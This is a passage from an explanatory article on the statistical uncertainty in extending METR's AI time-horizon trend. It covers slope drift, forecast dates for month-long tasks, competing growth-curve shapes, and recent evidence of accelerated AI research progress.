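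In a random walk, the average step depends only on the first and last points, because everything in between cancels out. Ten extra models in the middle of the record would therefore improve the estimate of the shock size but not the estimate of the slope. The slope estimate becomes more precise only as the record gets longer. A forecaster who fits only models released since early 2024 has less than three years of data as of November 2026, so slope error becomes the larger part of the uncertainty for forecasts beyond about late 2029.

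#### A frontier of record-setters

METR's trend follows frontier models, those at or near the best when they came out. Unlike a cost, the record for the longest time horizon cannot fall, so a symmetric interval can include impossible values. In the random-walk version of the invented series, the record is 4 hours and the 80% interval for three months later starts at 3.7 hours. If the forecast is for the record and not for a particular new model, the lower end should be 4 hours.

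Picking the model with the best score also tends to pick measurements that are too high. Suppose three labs release equally good models and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. The highest of the three measurements will on average be about 19% too high. If this happens equally at every date, it raises the trend line without changing its slope. If measurements at the top of the scale become noisier over time, or more labs compete for the record, the overestimate grows and makes the trend look steeper than it is.

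#### A slope that drifts

The assumption most likely to fail for AI is that the slope is constant. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and 131 days for models released since 2023.

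A good part of this apparent acceleration comes from METR's switch to an enlarged suite, because the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the older one. Some of it may also come from the units, because the nonlinearity that Nguyen and Fithian found would turn steady gains in underlying ability into a changing slope on METR's chart. A forecaster who extends the chart has to account for changes in slope whatever their cause.

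The choice of window can change a three-year forecast by more than the width of the 2025 paper's interval. METR's two January estimates of the doubling time, 131 days and 196 days, give forecasts that differ by a factor of 6.8 after three years, while the upper and lower ends of the 2025 interval differ by a factor of 4.1.

When the slope itself changes at random, errors grow faster than the formula allows, as Farmer and Lafond acknowledge in a footnote. The reason is that a change in slope affects every later step. A shock to the level adds the same amount to the error at all later dates, while a shift in the slope adds more each year. If the slope moves by a random amount with standard deviation q at the start of every year, the variance it adds after τ years is

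q² × τ(τ + 1)(2τ + 1)/6

which for large τ is close to q²τ³/3. The width grows with τ to the power 1.5, compared with at most τ in the formula for a constant slope.

The slope rose from 2.0 doublings a year in 2024 to 2.7 in 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt's figures. One change is very weak evidence for q, but setting q to 0.7 gives an idea of the scale.

| Years ahead | Standard error from slope drift alone, in doublings | As a factor either way |
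|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 37 |

For comparison, the 95% interval from 2025 extends about 1.7 doublings either way after five years. With this much drift, a forecaster who relied on that interval would be badly overconfident.

Drift also changes how much history to use. In the cost data, longer windows gave better forecasts. But if the slope drifts, old data describe a slope that no longer applies, and the average slope over a window of m years differs from the current slope with a variance of about q²m/3. Shocks add a variance of K²/m, which falls as the window grows. With q at 0.7 and lasting shocks of 1.17 doublings a year, as in the random-walk version of the invented series, the total variance is smallest for a window of about three years. Even then, the standard error of the slope is almost one doubling a year, on a trend of about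 three. Smaller shocks would favour a shorter window and reduce the error, so it is worth separating real shocks from measurement noise.

Estimates of the slope have mostly moved towards faster growth. Random drift in the slope would be as likely to reverse as to continue, so if growth is steadily accelerating, the forecast needs a different curve and not just a wider interval.

The most direct evidence that the slope has changed comes from a study METR published on 5 November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-specified tests is very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index of benchmark results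 has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for more than sampling error, METR judged the overall range to be 1.3 to 3.

If the new pace held for two years, the index would advance by 3.0 to 5.6 years' worth of progress at the old pace, using the 95% interval, or by 2.6 to 6 years' worth using METR's wider range. Neither range allows for a further change in pace. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty. If that is right, better models could raise the pace again. METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

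Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. METR also noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal. That would affect both the central forecast and the width of the interval, because forecast errors grow more slowly when the slope returns to an average than when it drifts without limit.

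## Why can the forecast date for month-long tasks span several years?

Many forecasts of AI progress give a date instead of a capability level. The forecaster picks a threshold, such as tasks that take a person a month, and works out the crossing date, when the extended trend line will reach it. An error in the line's level shifts this date by the same amount however far away the threshold is, but an error in the slope shifts it more for more distant thresholds.

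### From doublings to a date

Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at 167 hours, a month of working time, because people cannot work 24 hours a day. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might also learn the context of a job while doing it. Counting all 730 hours of a calendar month would have raised the threshold by 2.1 doublings.

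The date follows from the starting model's release date and two other numbers:

crossing date = release date + (doublings still needed × doubling time)

Lee gives a time horizon of about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Growing from 39 minutes to 167 hours (10,020 minutes) takes log₂(10,020/39), or 8.0, doublings. At 218 days each, slightly slower than the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues estimated, they would take 4.8 years and end in September 2029. The table shows how the wait changes with each input.

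| Assumption | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.0 | 218 days | 4.8 years |
| Starting level half as high | 9.0 | 218 days | 5.4 years |
| Starting level a tenth as high | 11.3 | 218 days | 6.8 years |
| Doubling time 10% longer | 8.0 | 240 days | 5.3 years |
| Doubling time twice as long | 8.0 | 436 days | 9.6 years |

If a forecast needs eight more doublings at 0.6 years each, halving the starting level adds one doubling and delays the date by 0.6 years. Doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. A doubling time only one-eighth longer would cause the same delay as halving the starting level. If only two doublings remained, the doubling time would have to be 50% longer to have that effect.

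Errors in the level of the trend can also shift the forecast date substantially. Kwa and colleagues compared how long different people took to fix issues in METR's own software, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers who knew the code. The AI results fitted the contractors' times. A forecast for a month of a maintainer's work would therefore need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 1.3 to 2.4 years at 207 days per doubling.

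Errors in the level and the slope also tend to push the date in the same direction. A fitted line pivots around the middle of its data, so a line that is too steep usually ends too high as well, and both errors make the crossing look too early. In the invented series of nine models, the fitted time horizon was 4 hours on the last release date and doubled every four months, so it reaches 167 hours after 21.5 months. The errors in the final level and the slope have a correlation of 0.84. The standard error of the crossing date is 3.0 months, but treating the two errors as independent would give 2.2.

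### Why late dates spread further than early ones

The wait until AI can complete month-long tasks is the number of doublings remaining divided by the number of doublings per year, so uncertainty about the growth rate makes the range of forecast dates lopsided. If six doublings remain and growth is three doublings a year, give or take one, the central estimate is two years. At four doublings a year the wait is a year and a half, which is six months shorter, and at two it is three years, which is twelve months longer.

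The range of possible dates becomes more lopsided as the growth rate becomes less certain. If growth is 10% faster or slower than estimated, the wait for month-long tasks shortens by 9% or lengthens by 11%, which is nearly symmetric. If growth is 50% faster or slower, the wait shortens by a third or doubles.

#### Fieller's interval

Fieller's interval, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, is a standard way to put a range around a ratio like this one. For each possible date x, the forecaster checks whether the data are consistent with the line being exactly at the threshold on that date, and the interval contains every date that passes:

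(ȳ + b(x − x̄) − y*)² ≤ t² s² × (1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Here b is the fitted slope, ȳ is the average of the models' horizons on the logarithmic scale, y* is the threshold on the same scale, and t is the multiplier for the chosen confidence level. The other symbols are as before. On a chart, this means drawing the confidence band around the line and finding where its upper and lower edges cross the threshold. The lower edge climbs more slowly than the line, so it crosses the threshold later.

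For the nine models, the 80% interval runs from 17.8 to 26.3 months after the last release. It extends 4.8 months later than the central estimate and 3.7 months earlier. The 95% interval extends 8.7 months later and 5.9 months earlier.

Using fewer models makes the interval much more lopsided. Suppose a forecaster fits the trend to only the last four models, which cover nine months, and gets the same line with the same scatter. The 80% interval then runs from 12 to 55 months after the last release. The 95% interval starts at about 7 months and has no upper limit, because four points with this much scatter are also consistent with a flat line, which would never reach the threshold. A forecaster who reports a finite 95% range from such data has assumed that growth will continue.

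#### When shocks accumulate

Under a random walk, the crossing date would be skewed even if the forecaster knew the average growth rate exactly. Statisticians call the time until a random walk first reaches a given level its first-passage time. If the remaining distance is a, the average growth rate μ and the variance of the shocks σ² per unit of time, then in the continuous version of the walk

average wait = a/μ, and variance of the wait = aσ²/μ³.

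The average date is the same as in the simple calculation. But the variance is inversely proportional to the cube of the growth rate μ, so halving μ makes the variance eight times larger.

With the lasting shocks assumed earlier for the invented series, the average wait is again 21.5 months, but the median is 20.7 months and the 80% range is about 14 to 30 months. The range extends further on the late side because a run of good shocks can remove only part of the wait, while a run of bad ones causes losses that later growth has to make up. Uncertainty about the average growth rate would push the late end out further.

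#### Real intervals lean both ways

Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, eight doublings would take 4.5 years, with a range of 3.6 to 5.3 years. The early end of this range is slightly further from the central estimate than the late end. Dividing by an uncertain slope stretches the late end, but METR's six years of data constrain the slope well enough that this effect is small, and irregularities in the data can outweigh it.

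Forecasts based on shorter records are skewed towards later dates. For models released since 2023, METR's January estimates of the doubling time were 165 days on the original task suite, with an interval of 129 to 211 days, and 131 days on the enlarged suite, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. In both cases the slow end is about 27% further from the central estimate than the fast end.

### METR's forecast from March 2025

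To see how sensitive the crossing date was to noise, Kwa and colleagues changed their data at random 10,000 times for each source of noise, and recalculated the date each time. They covered these sources:

- the limited number of tasks, by resampling the tasks
- luck in individual runs, by resampling the runs
- the limited number of models, by resampling the models
- the choice of analysis settings, by trying ten combinations, with and without extra weight for varied tasks and with different amounts of regularisation
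- error in the human times, by multiplying each task's length by a random factor drawn from the spread of real timings

The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Growth much slower than one doubling every eight months looked unlikely in the analysis, which limited how late the date could be.

The paper gives two ranges for when the trend will reach month-long tasks. The range in the introduction is mid-2028 to mid-2031, and the 80% interval in the discussion is mid-2028 to mid-2030. The second is probably the intended one, because it matches the stated width of two years and is symmetric around mid-2029. The first may be a looser range or an error.

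Extending only the 2024–2025 trend gave earlier dates, with half the probability between late 2026 and the end of 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this version because it rested on only seven frontier models. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, 6.5 doublings short of a month. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon reaches a month at the end of 2028. At the 143 days fitted to 2024 models, it does so in November 2027, so the choice of data window alone moves the date by more than a year.

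### What the interval left out

According to its caption, the sensitivity analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world validity, which account for most of the authors' uncertainty. The two-year interval therefore reflects only the smaller part of that uncertainty. If "most" means more than half of the variance, and the errors are roughly normal, an interval that included everything would be at least 2.8 years wide.

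Kwa and colleagues expected that any effect of training for agentic work, and later of automating AI research, would be to speed up the trend. Slower growth in computing power could slow it. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the factor of 1.3 to 3 that Infobae reported for Anthropic, the eight doublings in the o1 example would take between 1.6 and 3.7 years instead of 4.8. Such calculations still assume a constant rate after the change, so the dates would differ if growth kept accelerating or levelled off.

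#### Doubling times in other domains

Real-world validity could affect the slope of the trend as well as its level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, compares growth on METR's own tasks with growth on existing benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks had only overall scores available publicly, so METR estimated the time horizon from the score by assuming that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

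In software, mathematics contests and science questions, models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. At those rates, eight doublings take between 1.3 and 4 years. On Mock AIME, a question set modelled on an American mathematics contest, the doubling time was about three months, so eight doublings would take about two years. For Tesla's self-driving software it was about 20 months, so they would take more than 13 years. METR measured driving differently, based on how long the software goes between failures, so the comparison with software tasks is loose. Still, the gap between two years and 13 is several times wider than the 2025 forecast interval.

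The forecast date also depends on the type of task. Time horizons for tasks that require operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or a delay of about two years at four months per doubling.

METR treated each benchmark's result as noisy because many benchmarks had no human timings and the estimated trend was quite sensitive to the assumed task lengths. Kwa and colleagues had the same problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, where the estimated doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks. They suspected that annotators had underestimated how long the easy issues take, which would make progress look too fast.

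The benchmarks may also be unrepresentative. They cost little to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and researchers may tend to build them in fields where progress is about to happen. They barely cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR points out that the date when AI automates a whole field, such as AI research, will probably depend on the skills it acquires last. A forecast of that date should use the slowest relevant growth rate, which nobody has measured.

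### The same calculation in November 2026

The number of doublings left before month-long tasks has fallen sharply since 2025. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index rather than measuring it directly, but it roughly agrees with the press report of a working week on METR's new suite. From 40 hours, month-long tasks are 2.1 doublings away. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach them in 7.4 months, in spring or early summer 2027.

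Varying the doubling time across its assumed interval of 2.9 to 4.2 months changes the wait only from 6.0 to 8.7 months. The starting level now matters much more. The rough range given earlier for the newest models was 17 to 220 hours. They have already passed the threshold if the true figure is 220 hours, but need another year if it is 17.

The timing of releases also matters when the threshold is this close. The trend line rises smoothly, but the record rises only when a new model comes out. If a new frontier model arrived every three months, exactly on the line, the next three would reach about 71, 127 and 226 hours. The record would then pass 167 hours after nine months, although the line reaches that level after 7.4.

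Equally recent data on a different set of tasks gives a later date. The October horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks was a little over two hours. In March, agents' success rate had been only 23% on tasks of two to four hours and 13% on tasks of four to eight. Logistic curves through the March and October figures give a doubling time of about 3.5 to 5 months, depending on whether the two curves share a slope. A month-long horizon is about six doublings above the October level, so agents would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2029. This is later than the 2027 date mostly because the starting level is about four doublings lower. Two success rates for each month are weak evidence for a growth rate, and Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly since June would push the date later still.

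For more distant thresholds, the slope again becomes the main source of uncertainty. The next table starts from 40 hours and uses two ranges for the doubling time. The narrower is the range already used, 2.9 to 4.2 months. The wider runs from 89 days, METR's January estimate for models since 2024, to 196 days, its estimate for models since 2019.

| Threshold | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait at 2.9 to 4.2 months per doubling | Wait at 89 to 196 days per doubling |
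|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 6 to 9 months | 6 to 13 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 16 to 24 months | 16 to 36 months |
| Five working years (10,000 hours) | 8.0 | 23 to 33 months | 23 to 51 months |

Tasks that take five working years are now as many doublings in task length away as one-month tasks were from o1. The forecast dates differ by about ten months across the narrower range and by more than two years across the wider one.

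The 89-day doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. METR got 109 days for the same period on its original suite, and over eight doublings that difference moves the forecast date by more than five months. Tasks of five working years are also far longer than any METR had timed people doing by January, when it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more.

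## Can the data show whether growth is exponential, faster or levelling off?

Every date in the last table assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling comes quicker than the one before, AI could complete tasks that take a person five working years sooner than any of those dates. If growth levels off, it may never complete them. METR's measurements so far fit constant doubling, faster growth and levelling off about equally well.

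### Three equations

The three families are easiest to compare as equations for the logarithm of the time horizon H. With d for the number of months since a starting date, they are:

- Exponential: log₂ H = a + b·d
- Superexponential: log₂ H = a + b·d + c·d², with c greater than zero
- Logistic: log₂ H = log₂ C − log₂(1 + e^(−k(d − m)))

The exponential curve grows by b doublings every month. The superexponential curve grows by more doublings each month than the month before. In the logistic curve, C is the ceiling, k sets the early growth rate, and m is the date of the inflection point, when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the logistic curve is almost exactly a straight line on a log scale.

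A more extreme superexponential reaches infinity on a definite date D:

log₂ H = a − α·log₂(1 − d/D)

If every doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, the intervals add up to a finite total, and the trend would reach infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. For example, if the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months.

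### The case for each shape

METR argues for an exponential because, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, it fitted the data much better than a linear curve, which adds the same number of minutes each month, or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential also needs only two numbers, a level and a slope. Its R² is 0.98, meaning that it accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes METR's conclusion but reports the same R².

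The main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite 50% horizon. People can take on projects of any length, and although many long projects fail, length alone doesn't make success impossible. Such an AI would therefore succeed at least half the time on tasks of every length. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so anyone who expects such a system by a particular year must also expect growth to become faster than exponential before then.

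This argument doesn't establish when the curve bends. The horizon could double at a steady rate for ten years and then shoot up in the last few months. A more useful version is that later doublings may take less effort because they require fewer new skills. Someone who can plan a month of work, notice mistakes and recover from them already has most of the skills needed for two months. But later doublings could also take more effort, because success on a two-month task takes longer to confirm than success on a two-hour one, which makes training harder.

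Superexponential growth could also come from AI speeding up AI research, since better models would then shorten the time to the next improvement.

The case for a logistic curve is that growth uses up something finite. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes a sizable share of spending on computing power. A developer can multiply a small budget item tenfold, but not one that already takes half the budget. Spending on AI agents has a similar limit. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the figure to about $780,000 a day, so this growth has to slow. But a limit on one input does not determine when the time horizon will level off or at what length, because developers can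 turn to other inputs.

The apparent shape of growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" need a measure on which each extra unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. No measure of AI capability has this property. Forecasters can still predict how the time horizon itself will grow, but that won't show whether some underlying ability is growing in the same way.

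### Curves that agree until now

The invented series of nine models shows why the fit cannot distinguish between these kinds of growth. The exponential line fitted to the series doubles every four months and reaches 4 hours on the last release date. The table compares it with a superexponential curve and a logistic curve. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite five years after the last release. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 40 hours.

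| Months from the last release | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 3.8 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| −12 | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 0 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| +12 | 32 hours | 63 hours | 19 hours |
| +24 | 256 hours | 2,200 hours | 35 hours |
| +36 | 2,048 hours | 330,000 hours | 39 hours |

Over the two years of data, the curves stay within about 16% of the exponential, while individual models scatter around it by a factor of 1.4. A straight line fitted to points lying exactly on the superexponential curve would have an R² of 0.998, so METR's R² of 0.98 is not evidence against moderate curvature.

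If the superexponential curve is true, data from nine models with this much scatter would on average favour it over the best-fitting straight line by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. Another year of data, with a new model every three months, would raise the odds to a little over 4 to 1. By then, the two curves' forecasts for the following year would differ by a factor of nearly nine.

The ceiling of a logistic curve is just as hard to estimate. Suppose the early growth is the same as in the exponential, and only the ceiling is unknown. With no ceiling, the last model's horizon is 4 hours. With a ceiling of 400 hours it is 3.96 hours, and with a ceiling of 40 hours it is 3.64. An 8% error in one measurement can therefore change the estimated ceiling tenfold, and METR's intervals for single models extend at least a factor of two in each direction. METR itself objects to logistic fits because, when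 only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. The same objection applies to estimating a singularity date, since the superexponential curve in the example is also nearly straight over the period with data.

### The difficulty of each doubling

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models the shape of the growth curve with a single parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. A value of 1 gives exponential growth if effort grows steadily, a value below 1 gives faster-than-exponential growth, and a value above 1 gives growth that slows. Thomas Kwa of METR, lead author on the original time-horizon paper, has said that this parameter can move the date of an "automated coder", an AI able to take over an AI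 company's programming, between 2028 and 2050.

A simplified calculation shows why the effect is so large. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes g times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

3.6 × (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1) months.

The threshold in the table is a horizon of 125 working years (250,000 hours), which forecasters have associated with the automated coder. It is 12.6 doublings away.

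| g | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17 months | Spring 2028 |
| 0.9 | 27 months | Early 2029 |
| 1.0 | 45 months | Late summer 2030 |
| 1.1 | 7 years | Late 2033 |
| 1.2 | 13 years | Spring 2040 |

Each doubling takes g times as long as the one before, so the effect of g compounds. At g = 1.2, the twelfth doubling takes more than seven times as long as the first, and at g = 0.8 it takes less than a tenth as long. The calculation leaves out any further speed-up from AI doing research, which would bring the dates forward.

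The superexponential curve in the invented example corresponds to g = 0.945, which a forecaster could barely distinguish from 1 with two years of data. That difference alone moves the forecast date by a year. If a forecaster chooses g mostly by judgement, the date therefore depends largely on judgement too.

### A Bayesian reanalysis

One of the most thorough attempts to compare the shapes on METR's real data is *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post from early 2026. Its author used item response theory, which examiners have used since the 1960s to score students who face questions of varying difficulty. Each AI model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them:

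p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(ability − difficulty)))

Here s is how sharply a particular task separates strong models from weak ones. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes people, but it also has a random part, because when two tasks each take people an hour, one can be much harder than the other for an AI. METR's own curve treats two such tasks as equally hard.

The author then modelled ability as a function of release date, trying four shapes: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law (ability grows as time raised to some power) and an S-curve that levels off. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. The straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

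The author compared the shapes by estimating how well each would predict a result left out of the fit, then adding up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The totals differed by at most about 6 points across the dataset, which the author treats as a tie. Leaving out single results tests how well a curve fills gaps among models already measured, but it is a weak test of how well the curve extends beyond the newest model, where the shapes disagree.

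| Shape | Date for "1 month" (95% interval) | Date for 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

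For the nearer threshold, the central dates of the first three shapes span ten months. For 125 years they span 31 months, more than the 28-month width of the straight line's interval. The straight line's central date also falls after the end of the quadratic's interval. A 95% interval from any one of these shapes therefore does not account for the risk that the shape is wrong, and anyone who wants a single range has to decide how much weight to give each shape.

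The author also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, but the singularity's estimated date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law allowed growth either faster or slower than exponential, and under it the author found no support for slower growth. All the intervals are too narrow because the author treated the human task times as exactly known.

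#### What "1 month" means

The post never defines a month, and its dates are not directly comparable with METR's. If the straight line reaches one month in September 2028 and doubles every 4.3 months, it would have stood at about 40 minutes in November 2025 using METR's month of 167 working hours, or about 3 hours using a calendar month of about 730 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, at nearly 5 hours. That is much closer to the second figure, so the post almost certainly uses calendar time. The straight line would then reach METR's month around December 2027, about nine months earlier than September 2028.

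The same method gives a rough check on the forecasts. For September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the straight line predicts a horizon of about 15 hours and the quadratic predicts 25 to 30. Press reports give a horizon of around 40 hours for recent models, including Astra, which is closer to the quadratic's forecast. This is only slight evidence for the quadratic, because the frontier was already above the fitted line in 2025 and METR measured the new figure on a different task suite.

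#### Replies from METR

A METR researcher replied that the author had used only models from the newer suite. The researcher expected that with data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, the best fits would be a straight line and a slightly superexponential power law. The author refitted all four shapes to the combined data, and the scores differed by only about 3 points. With the older models included, the data had a visible kink where the pace changed in 2024, and no single smooth curve fit it well. The author thought a line with a break would look better but did not fit one.

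The post also claims that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. It distinguishes the horizon for a task of average difficulty for its length from the horizon for a task picked at random. The random-task horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower it more than easy tasks raise it. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the post gave about 110 minutes for the average task and 5 minutes for the random one. The METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition because it fits its curve to all tasks of each length.

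A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and also preferred the random-task definition, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably differ because many task lengths are guesses. The post's model counts errors in these guesses as real differences in difficulty, whereas the statistician calculated the horizons using only tasks with human timings.

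This dispute is about the level of the trend, but how much it shifts the dates depends on the trend's shape. Switching from the average task to the random one delays the post's "1 month" date at 80% success by 20 months with the straight line, 14 with the power law and 11 with the quadratic.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

Ge and colleagues reach a more sceptical conclusion from METR's data. They fitted a sigmoid (logistic) curve to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found one far in the future. Ge and colleagues argued from the earlier date that a plateau soon was at least plausible.

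The early date depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured fit. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR works with its logarithm. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, which must be in squared minutes given the size of the horizons, so its typical error was about 5 minutes. That is 4% of GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes but more than GPT-4's entire horizon of 4 minutes. A curve can therefore be wrong by a factor of two for every early model with little effect on the mean squared error, so its shape depends mainly on the few newest models. METR's exponential had a typical error of 18 minutes, but METR had not chosen it to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable.

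Later measurements soon contradicted the fitted curve. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which for this curve was June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for the models released on either side of that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, so the ceiling must have been between about 3 and 4 hours. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were both higher. Even the bottom of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart eleven days after the date on the preprint.

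Ge and colleagues said their goal was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They did not offer the sigmoid as a forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their fit shows that a different, seemingly defensible choice of error measure can produce a plateau. It also illustrates METR's warning about ceilings and why an early logistic fit is poor evidence that growth is about to stop.

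#### Two technologies multiplied together

Their other model has more to say about why growth might slow. It separates the ability of the base model from the extra ability that comes from training it to reason step by step:

H = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

If base-model and reasoning capabilities each follow a sigmoid over time, the inflection point falls on 21 November 2024 for base models and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base-model growth was fading just as reasoning took over, so the combined trend looked like one unbroken exponential.

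Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for the product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, all k are growing and the product grows exponentially. As each sigmoid levels off, the growth rate falls by about 1/k of its original value, and after the last inflection the product is flat. Keeping the original rate requires a new technology for each one that levels off. Extending METR's trend line therefore assumes that developers will keep finding them, as they have for the past decade.

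The sigmoid version had a typical error of 14 minutes, compared with 54 minutes for a version using exponentials. Ge and colleagues treat this as evidence for the sigmoid. But the exponential version's whole error could come from missing one of the 15 models by about three and a half hours, so the comparison is weak evidence about the general shape of the trend.

The slowdown that the sigmoid model predicts has not clearly appeared. After a sigmoid's inflection point, the horizon should gain fewer hours each month, whereas a steady doubling time requires it to gain more. The estimates went from "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview to about a working week for the models of late 2026, which looks like continued growth. This does not rule out the sigmoid model, because the earlier figure is only a lower bound and the true gain may be smaller.

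### What the Anthropic report implies

Forecasters have been quick to infer the shape of the trend from single results. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which forecast 4 hours by the end of that year. The curve was indeed far too high, since METR put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 42 minutes. In November 2026, the evidence that attracted attention suggested faster growth.

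METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a roughly twofold speed-up in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. A steady rise in such an index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user's notes on METR's graph. A steeper rise would mean a shorter doubling time. If the index is a fair guide, the 95% interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8 times, rules out a single exponential for Anthropic's models over the whole period.

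A single change of pace is compatible with several futures. The table uses the central estimate of 1.9 for that change and shows the progress each future would bring over the next two years, measured in years at the old pace.

| What happens next | Progress over two years |
|---|---|
| The pace falls back to the old one | 2.0 years' worth |
| The new pace stays constant | 3.8 years' worth |
| The pace rises by the same factor again in the second year | 5.5 years' worth |

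The first row is the natural interpretation if the speed-up came mostly from one unusually large model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises this possibility for Mythos Preview, which may belong to a new and larger class of Anthropic models. If so, growth could slow again as computing power returns to its trend.

METR's report is evidence against that explanation, though it doesn't refute every form of it. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. dprkay redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that it fitted the data quite well if the slope also rose to 1.63 times its old value. Allowing ten weeks after the jump for researchers to make use of the new model raised the factor to 1.69. A jump with no change of slope did not match METR's assessment. dprkay also thought the whole pattern might be noise, given the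 very wide error bars.

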